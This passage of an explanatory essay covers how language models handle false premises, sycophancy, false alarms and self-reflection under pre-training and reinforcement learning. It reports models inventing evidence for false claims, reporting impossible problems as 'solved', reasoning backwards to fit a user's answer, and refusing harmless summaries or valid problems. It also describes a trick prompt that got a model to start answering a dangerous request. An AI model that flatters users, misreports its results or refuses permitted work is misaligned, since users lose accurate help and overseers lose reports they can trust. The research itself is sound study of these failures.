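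Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgement to what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the two written results digit by digit. These heads detect whether the numbers match, and two results that are wrong in the same way also match. A linear probe could read the correct sum from the model's vectors only in higher layers, too late for the comparison to use it.

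To test this explanation, the researchers added the layer 22 vector at the first digit of the equation's result to the layer 1 vector at the second digit. Accuracy on problems with two matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Evidently, most of the network could use the correct sum if it was available early enough. Writing out the calculation before judging it might help for the same reason, although models also miss errors in their own chains of thought.

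The experiment covers only single-digit addition in small models, and larger models may do the computation differently. But it shows that a consistency check can miss a false statement. The developer's message would also pass such a check, because no part of it contradicts another.

### False claims in ordinary requests

A false presupposition is something untrue that a question takes for granted. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how models respond to such questions, using about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge. For each claim, they had five requests that expressed it with increasing strength. With an invented claim, the levels look like this:

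| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Does vinegar cure migraines? |
| Mild | I think vinegar might cure migraines. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | Given the studies showing that vinegar cures migraines, how does it work? |
| Writing request | Write an article about how vinegar cures migraines. |
| Writing demand | Write a report proving that vinegar cures migraines, and cite the research. |

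Six models replied with and without reasoning, meaning a chain of thought before the answer. GPT-5 Mini used minimal reasoning instead of none. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. A reply to a false claim counted as accurate only if it disagreed.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. At the strongest level, they failed to challenge 37 to 70%. The overall gain also combines different changes on true and false claims:

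| Model | Accuracy on false claims, without and with reasoning | Accuracy on true claims, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 45.1%, 58.1% | 64.2%, 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7%, 67.2% | 76.8%, 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7%, 66.3% | 80.0%, 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3%, 68.3% | 74.3%, 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6%, 73.2% | 70.4%, 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6%, 73.7% | 87.2%, 86.2% |

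Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain came from true claims. Qwen 3 8B challenged many more false claims when it reasoned, but supported fewer true ones. Since models were less often neutral when they reasoned, Qwen probably also disagreed with more true claims, so part of its improvement may come from disagreeing more often with any claim, true or false.

The researchers also read 240 replies that supported false claims, along with the chains of thought behind them. In 57% of cases, the chain of thought expressed uncertainty, but the model still supported the claim. It usually did so by introducing small factual errors while collecting evidence and building on them until it reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of cases, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. About 12% of the failures contained invented evidence, nearly always at the two highest levels.

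The prompts at those two levels are requests for text that supports a claim, which a user preparing for a debate may want. The models may therefore have left some of the claims unchallenged because they were following a reasonable request, though this doesn't excuse made-up evidence. The tests date from December 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) found a similar problem when it tested eleven models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations. In one example, a user asks for a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. The models pointed out the flaw in 51.5% of cases on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so in 60.0%. When models did point out a flaw, they usually identified its cause correctly. The scores depend only on the final reply, so they don't measure how often a model detected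 a flaw without mentioning it.

### Impossible problems marked as solved

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, separated noticing a flaw from reporting it, and they used much newer models. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other changed one value or assumption to make the situation impossible. They checked every answer with two independent numerical methods. They then gave the problems to 14 models without warning them about flaws, and required each reply to report a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it reported "cannot solve" or gave no answer.

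In one flawed problem, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Four models responded like this:

| Model | Treatment of the gauge reading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Pointed out the contradiction and gave no numbers | Cannot solve |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Pointed out the contradiction, ignored the reading and solved the corrected problem | Solved |
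| Claude Sonnet 5 | Took the reading as proof that the end stayed down | Solved |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Based its answer on the reading | Solved |

GPT-6 Astra and two other models rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 out of 90. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they answered a corrected problem and reported "solved". In five of those 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program that read only the structured part of the reply would have missed it.

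An engineer reading the whole reply would have seen the problem, and correcting an obvious slip openly is often helpful. Eight of the 12 cases came from the beam problems, where ignoring one reading is a natural correction. AI models rated what each reply recognised, and no human checked the ratings.

Older models failed in other ways. In 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. A model can therefore state a flaw without the flaw affecting its calculation.

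Skill at solving problems didn't determine whether a model rejected flawed ones either. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only seven.

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models. In one condition they kept the original prompt. In the other, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but still gave no instruction to check for flaws. The table gives the results with "cannot solve" first and with "flawed" second:

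| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12, then 30 of 30 | 28, then 30 of 30 | 12, then 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9, then 30 of 30 | 24, then 19 of 30 | 8, then 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27, then 30 of 30 | 29, then 25 of 30 | 26, then 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0, then 15 of 16 | 11, then 7 of 16 | 0, then 7 |

The new format made three models far more likely to reject flawed problems, but three models solved four or five fewer valid ones. For Sonnet 5.5, the loss was slightly larger than the gain. The new wording may have both prompted the models to check for flaws and given them a better way to report them. The results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs with the original prompt, but only 12 in the retest. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company changed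 the model or its replies vary that much.

### Why prediction favours going along

In an exam or FAQ, the same person usually writes the questions and the answers, so the premises are nearly always sound. If a value in a mechanics problem looks wrong, it may be a misprint, and a solution that corrects it without comment is a plausible continuation. On a forum, a reader who finds a question confused may not reply.

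Text does contain corrections. Shafiei and colleagues mention an earlier dataset of Reddit questions, including "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store current. But writers probably answer most questions as posed. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do, so this part of the explanation is only plausible.

The earlier formula for latent variables shows why good judgement isn't enough. If the hidden fact is whether a message contains a flaw, and nobody objects to sound messages, it reduces to

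P(objection | message) = P(flaw | message) × P(objection | flaw, message)

Suppose a model's internal state implies a 95% chance that the developer's evidence is inadequate, but only 30% of people who answer such messages point this out. The loss is lowest when the model gives an objection a probability of 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285. Complete certainty about the flaw would raise this only to 0.3. The factor of 0.3 reflects how often people object, and a prompt or later training can change it without improving the model's judgement.

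The way a reply begins can also delay an objection. In another of Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a trick prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to start answering a dangerous request. Features for harmful requests became active as it wrote, but it broke off only at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". When the researchers suppressed the features that mark a new sentence and let the attention patterns change in response, the model kept answering. The experiment tested refusal, not the correction of a false premise, but a model that has begun a reply with "Thursday is better because" may similarly have to finish the sentence before it can object.

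### What preference training adds

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Preference training can cause it if raters favour replies that agree with them, which is easy to do when they can't check the facts. Under a standard theory of this training, the odds of an objection against a reply that goes along change like this:

odds after = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

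Here p is the share of raters who prefer the objection, and β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose the model initially objects 30% of the time and β is 0.1. If 40% of raters prefer the objection, the model ends up objecting less than 1% of the time. If 60% prefer it, the model objects 96% of the time. Real training won't reach this theoretical optimum exactly, but a mild preference among raters can still make the model much more or much less likely to object.

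A sycophantic model may also adjust its reasoning to fit the user's answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving a cosine it couldn't compute, and included an answer that the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model worked backwards from that answer, choosing an intermediate result that would lead to it.

Sycophancy is hard to tell apart from the habit of answering questions as posed. A sycophantic model should agree more when the user expresses a belief, and Sathyanathan and colleagues found more agreement as the presupposition became stronger. But next-token prediction can also explain this, because a text that opens by citing evidence for a claim usually goes on to support it. The mechanics problems contain no opinion to agree with, so sycophancy is a less natural explanation for those failures than the habit of solving problems as given,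 or training that rewards an answer over none.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) provide some evidence that separate mechanisms are involved. They gave models trivia questions with the same wrong answer attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Attributing the answer to the source overturned 45 to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most models it had more effect than attributing it to the user.

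The researchers then computed one direction for each kind of note from the models' internal vectors and removed it. In Qwen3.5 27B, the rate of wrong answers changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |

Two other models showed the same pattern. So a model's tendency to agree with its user is at least partly separate from its tendency to trust text presented as reliable, and training that reduces one may not reduce the other. All of these were chat models, so the results don't show which stage of training produced either tendency.

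Changing the later training gives more direct evidence about its role. Kumar and Chopra cite work in which fine-tuning on synthetic data reduced sycophancy, and other work in which training models to be warmer made them agree more with mistaken beliefs. Later training can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, but these results don't show how much was there beforehand. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same model before and after preference training, on requests that differ only in whether the user states a belief.

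### Objections to sound requests

A model that objected to everything would catch every false premise and get a top score on some benchmarks. All 700 questions in *MultiHoax* contain a false premise, and "I do not know" is the only correct option, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. The detection rate in *RPCBench* also covers only flawed requests.

Yang and Wang's results show how misleading this can be. GPT-OSS 120B rejected ten of the 30 flawed mechanics problems, three more than Claude Opus 4.8 in its first run. But it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid ones, and its only stated objection each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

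False alarms also vary by task. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion weights and is available to app developers. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions but refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts. Yet it confidently answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises. Three other small models refused none of the texts and confidently answered 7% to 26% of the false-premise questions.

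Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance, because most messages contain no serious flaw. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 messages rest on a false premise, and a model objects to 90% of these but also to 10% of the sound ones. It would raise 18 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 unjustified objections. Both versions of the model would score 90% on a benchmark of only flawed messages. But a developer who used the first version would get more than five needless warnings for every useful one, and might well start to ignore them all.

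## Which of these abilities come from pre-training, and which from later training?

Current reasoning models often seem to check their own work. Partway through a calculation, they write something like "Wait, is that correct?" and go back over a step. Researchers call this reflection. It resembles the way a good reply questions the developer's claim about the mock, and researchers have studied its origin much more closely than the origins of test proposals or objections to false premises.

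The company DeepSeek concludes that self-reflection and verification emerged, in the broad sense of the word, through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. On mathematics problems, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses became much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent.

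The base model may already have been able to check its work, even though the reward contained nothing about checking. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), states that the base model had already seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" in its mathematical and code-related text. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team clarified the kinds of training data it had used after comments from peer reviewers. According to the supplement, the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning identified and strengthened the good ones. The main text makes the stronger claim that the model "autonomously develops advanced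 problem-solving strategies".

### Errors planted in chains of thought

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI looked for reflection in models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. It tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights on six sets of questions about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In one setting, the researchers planted small errors in a correct chain of thought so that it led to a wrong answer. They then gave a checkpoint the question, the faulty reasoning and the word "Wait,", and let it continue. In the other, the faulty reasoning was the model's own, on questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

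| Measure | Planted errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a question set and a checkpoint with at least one correction | 231 of 240 | 154 of 240 |
| Correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute, across the six sets | 0.70 to 0.84, mean 0.76 | 0.09 to 0.69, mean 0.36 |

The counts in the first row are weak evidence, because one correct answer is enough for a pair to count and some sets contained hundreds of questions. The correlation of 0.76 is stronger evidence, but it applies only to planted errors.

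The result also depends on Essential AI's generous scoring rule, which counts every correct answer after faulty reasoning as reflection, even if the model never mentions an error. A model could get such an answer by ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem from scratch, or by guessing. Models with more training also solve more of the original questions, so their accuracy after a planted error would probably rise even if they had learned nothing about checking for errors. A fairer test would compare each checkpoint's accuracy after a planted error with its accuracy on the same questions without one.

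A stricter measure counted only the continuations that another model, DeepSeek-V3, identified as explicitly acknowledging an error. On three of the question sets, human labels confirmed at least 95% of the continuations DeepSeek-V3 flagged, though it missed 24 to 39% of the real cases. On planted errors, the rate of explicit acknowledgement rose with training compute in all six sets, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85. A 7-billion-weight checkpoint trained on only 198 billion tokens continued one problem with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" These results are good evidence that pre-training teaches models to point out some errors.

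However, the researchers supplied the word "Wait,", which is a strong hint that something is wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, they also tried leaving it out and replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy was lowest without a hint, although it still improved with pre-training, and highest with the explicit admission. The results for "Wait," alone fitted a simple formula:

accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b

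Here e is the share of continuations in which the model explicitly reflected, a is the accuracy after the model admitted an error, and b is the accuracy without a hint when the model didn't mention an error. If e is 0.4, a is 0.6 and b is 0.2 (invented numbers), the accuracy is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. Part of the improvement from further pre-training therefore came from models taking "Wait," as a sign of an error more often.

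Without such a hint, a base model may hardly ever reflect. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and found explicit reflection in only about 0.6% of its answers, or about three. When they gave the model the beginning of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before the reasoning model had reflected, the rate rose to 18.6%. They take this as a sign of a hidden capacity for reflection.

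Some of that increase may be imitation. Reasoning models write in a chatty style ("Okay, so I need to"), and text in this style often continues with "wait". A base model could predict "wait" from the style alone, without having found anything to correct.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced this word through the training of 120 models. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems and counted how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 tokens. OLMo 3 is especially useful here because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. These are the results for the version with 7 billion weights:

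| After this stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Long-context training (the base model) | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the base model | 12.68 | 84.9% |

The word became about a hundred times as frequent during mid-training, when Ettinger and colleagues added worked reasoning to the text. It was already common when reinforcement learning later made it about two and a half times as frequent. Someone who saw only the reinforcement learning might conclude that the model had discovered reflection during that stage.

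Kou and colleagues also examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from nine base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the models still used the word less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One model with 32 billion weights solved 10.8% of problems before training and 91.4% after, when it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. In the other run, which trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the rate rose to 0.29, and the model used the word mostly to correct itself. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning models' solutions began using "wait", although their base models had hardly used it.

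Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model didn't use the word once in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control run with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so the cause wasn't simply pressure to write shorter solutions.

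This evidence concerns only the word "wait", and a model can reflect without writing it. It might start the correction with "However", or just replace a wrong number. In three of the reinforcement learning runs without "wait", when a sentence opened with a word on the researchers' list of possible signs of revision, that word was almost always "however". The low rate of "wait" after OLMo 3's pre-training is also weak evidence of whether the model could reflect, because it solved almost no problems at that stage. The base version of OLMo 2 7B rarely writes "wait" either (0.16 times per 1,000 tokens), but checkpoints from the same family could use the word to correct planted errors when Essential AI supplied it. These models seem to have had some ability to reflect, even though they didn't habitually write "wait" themselves.

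### Does "wait" signal an error?

Kou and colleagues came closer to measuring the ability with a test that also used planted errors. They took the beginning of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. OLMo 3 continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate HR is how often this happened after an error, and the false-alarm rate FA is how often it happened when there was no error. They combined the two into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

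d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that writes "wait" equally often with and without an error has a d′ of 0, however often it writes it. A second measure, c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FA)], shows how readily the model uses the word, with lower values meaning more readily. For "wait" alone, the results were:

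| OLMo 3 7B | After an error | Without an error | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

After reinforcement learning, d′ is z(0.737) − z(0.254) = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29. For the whole list of words, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09.

The base model thus already distinguished errors from correct steps, and reinforcement learning made it better at doing so. If reinforcement learning had only made "wait" more common everywhere, d′ would have stayed about the same. However, the base model had been through mid-training, so its score doesn't show what pre-training alone had taught it. The gain also depended on what training the model had already had. When OLMo 3 had already been fine-tuned on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning raised d′ only from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-weight version and lowered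 it from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-weight version.

The test doesn't check whether the model then fixed the error, and it would give no credit to a model that corrected itself without using any of the listed words. Using another model as a judge could avoid this problem, but its judgments may differ from those of human experts. In a sample of 60 sentences, human experts found that the share of sentences revising an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9% with reinforcement learning. With one AI judge, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9% on the same sentences.

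### From matching text to earning rewards

Reinforcement learning can change these rates because the model's probabilities no longer have to match the frequencies in the training text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives the model's response y to a prompt x a reward r, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training tries to maximise the average reward:

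J = average of r(x, y) over prompts x and the model's own responses y

DeepSeek's method compared 16 responses to each question, as the recipe for OLMo 2 1B did, and gave each one an "advantage":

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training step raises the probabilities of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers those in the wrong ones. A small penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

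This changes which behaviour is best. In an earlier example, a model that was 95% certain of a flaw in the developer's evidence gave an objection a probability of only 0.285, to match the training text. If a reward depended on objecting to such messages, the best probability would be close to 1. But if every training problem has a solution, a reply of "cannot solve" never earns a reward, and training will make it rarer. This may be one reason some models marked impossible mechanics problems as solved.

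The reward also doesn't identify which sentence made a response succeed. DeepSeek's method gives every token in a response the same advantage. A "wait" that tends to appear in correct solutions will therefore become more frequent even if it didn't help, and a useful one can disappear if solutions without it succeed as often. This fits the finding that training recipes differed in their effect on the use of "wait", and perhaps also the coding agents' different habits of writing tests.

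Finally, the method can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. If all 16 responses are wrong, none is better than the average, so the correctness reward provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, but the chance is only 0.16% if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

### What reinforcement learning can do with rare examples

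In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show how much can depend on strengthening a rare behaviour. They trained small transformers to find the parity of a list of bits, which is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples gave only the answer, while longer ones gave the parity of the bits so far after each bit. Each step in a long example is easy to learn, but going directly from 50 bits to the answer is extremely hard.

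When a quarter of the examples were long, next-token training produced a model that wrote a long, correct solution a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of cases, it gave a short answer that was correct only half the time. In total, 62.5% of its sampled answers were correct (25% + 37.5%).

With greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token, the same model did no better than chance. The first token of a long solution is the parity of the first bit, which equals the bit itself. A short answer matches that bit half the time by luck. So 25% of all responses are long and start with this token, while 37.5% are short and consist only of this token. After writing it, the model stops, because stopping is more probable than continuing. If p is the share of long examples, continuing becomes more probable only when p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3. Tsilivis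 and colleagues observed a threshold near this value in their experiments and proved it for a simplified model.

Now suppose training keeps only the correct responses and fits the model to them. Of all responses, 62.5% were correct and 25% were both correct and long, so long solutions make up 40% of the new training text, which is already above the threshold. Each further round doubles the odds of a long solution, so the share rises to 57% and then 73%. In the experiments, reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from 50% to 100% after a small number of examples, while next-token training alone was still at chance after about 10 million. The responses also grew from one token to 50. So a model whose responses get longer during training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, has not necessarily invented a new way to reason.

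Reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it started too early in next-token training, and next-token training eventually succeeded on its own with only 11 or 12 bits. The mathematical proof covers a series of linear models, not transformers. Its most important assumption is that long solutions aren't vanishingly rare in the training text. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this reasonable for text from the internet, and they found similar behaviour in Llama models trained on a mixture of long and short solutions to mathematics problems. But the result doesn't cover kinds of reasoning that the text never demonstrates.

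### New abilities or better odds?

It's debatable whether reinforcement learning added an ability in the parity experiment. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to perfect, but the model was already writing correct solutions a quarter of the time beforehand. Researchers have disputed the same question about real models since 2025.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, an effect often called sharpening. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

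1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that reinforcement learning changes these rates to 60% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 3.5% and the trained model 30%. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages 50% because it never solves the second.

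Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on every mathematics benchmark they tried, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also tended to assign fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. In contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions let models solve problems that their base models couldn't.

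The base model could have reached some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the base model's correct solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, it had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly. On AIME, this was true of five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. They report the same overall pattern on programming problems, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. But the programming comparisons started from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they don't show what a base model could do.

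The experiments are good evidence that a model can get much better at solving problems in one attempt without gaining a new ability. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't create new abilities, since they cover particular training runs on fairly small models. The loss of coverage is also ambiguous, because a trained model's responses vary less. A solution may be missing from 256 attempts because it has become rare, even if the model could still produce it under other conditions. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

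*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which orders problems so that a model can earn rewards on easier ones before it faces those it can't yet solve. In principle, this could help where a model would otherwise fail every attempt and have no reward to learn from. If a problem needs two independent steps, and a base model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Practicing each step separately could raise both probabilities to 0.9, and the model would then solve the problem 81% of the time. A test that gave the base model 1,024 attempts would almost certainly count this ability as new, even though training had only strengthened steps the model could already do occasionally.

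The dispute is therefore partly about when a behaviour is unlikely enough to count as absent. Kou and colleagues cite further studies that support sharpening, and others in which mid-training determines how well a model responds to reinforcement learning. They also cite *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2026 paper by Constantin Venhoff and others, whose title offers a compromise. The distinction between knowing how and knowing when matters to the developer at the online shop, who sees only one reply. If a model would question the mocked tests in one reply out of 50, then for practical purposes it doesn't question them. Later training that raises this to 30 out of 50 would make a practical difference even if it added no new ability.

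None of these studies measured objections to a user's premises, and mathematics may be a poor guide to them. A program can check a numerical answer, but it can't check whether an objection is justified unless someone has already labelled the flawed messages. Preference training also affects how often models object, since it can cause sycophancy. How much each training stage contributes to proposing tests and raising objections remains unknown.

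### Is a finished model still a next-token predictor?

The different training stages have also led to disagreement about whether to call the finished models next-token predictors. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper describes asking a small base model who was president in 1880. The model continued the text with an invented political biography. Piper, who also objects to the label "stochastic parrot", argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't respond like this because they are no longer simply next-token predictors.

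Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. He was replying to readers who objected that the later stages only add layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, he argues, but a person solving an equation isn't thinking about either. He adds that, according to a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude predicts line breaks, which is literally next-token prediction, and found a geometric procedure for representing and comparing lengths.

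This is a good argument against inferring from the objective that a model contains only word statistics, but it doesn't show which procedures a model does contain. The objective also still visibly affects a model's behavior. The parity model, for example, had learned a reliable method but used it only a quarter of the time, because that was how often the method appeared in its training text.

In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (2026), the blogger Garrin McGoldrick accepts that label for base models but objects to it for models trained with reinforcement learning. Pre-training makes a token more probable because it came next in an existing text, whereas reinforcement learning makes a token more probable because it was part of a response that earned a high reward. McGoldrick compares a chess program that predicts grandmasters' moves with an ideal one that has explored every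 possible game and picks the move most likely to win. It would be strange to call the second program a move predictor.

The analogy makes clear how the objective changes but exaggerates how much the model explores. A language model samples from probabilities that it first learned by prediction, so it rarely tries anything those probabilities make very unlikely. McGoldrick also writes that reinforcement learning lets a model learn from ideas never seen in its training data, which is close to a claim that Yue and colleagues dispute.

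The critics of both writers are right that a finished model still assigns a probability to every possible next token and that a program still adds one token at a time. But reinforcement learning changes what those probabilities mean. Before reinforcement learning, the parity model gave a long solution a probability of 25%, which was an accurate estimate of how often such solutions occurred in its training text. Afterwards, it nearly always wrote a long solution, which made it worse at predicting that text but much better at finding the parity.

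## What does next-token prediction fail to teach?

The parity model learned a reliable method from next-token training but rarely used it. On some other tasks, next-token training produces no working method, even with plenty of examples and a network that could carry out the solution.

### A star with one hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a simple puzzle with this property. Several paths of equal length lead away from a central node, like the arms of a star. A network reads a shuffled list of the links between nodes, then the start (always the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm). It must write out the path between them.

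Suppose the links are 41→5, 12→30, 7→41, 30→3, 5→8 and 7→12, the start is 7 and the goal is 3. From 7 the path could go to 41 or 12, and nothing about these two nodes shows which is right. Working backwards from 3 is easy, because only 30 leads to 3 and only 12 leads to 30. The answer is 7, 12, 30, 3.

During training, the network predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes. This standard way of training a language model is called teacher forcing. When the network predicts 30, its input already includes 12, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 12. The same shortcut works for 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

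The shortcut doesn't work for the node right after the start, because two links begin with 7. To get that node right, the network has to trace the path back from the goal before it writes anything. If the trace takes four steps, with ten possible operations at each, there are 10,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one may do no better than guessing. The later nodes show the steps of the trace, so they could have guided the search. But once the network predicts them with the shortcut, they have almost no loss and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Pre-caching can't help either, because it relies on errors at later tokens.

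The researchers trained networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which had already been pre-trained on text:

| Graph | Guessing | Standard training | Path written backwards | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
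| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the network chose an arm at random. A small transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, did no better. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start, GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end more than 99% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 arms, where the model hadn't learned the shortcut.

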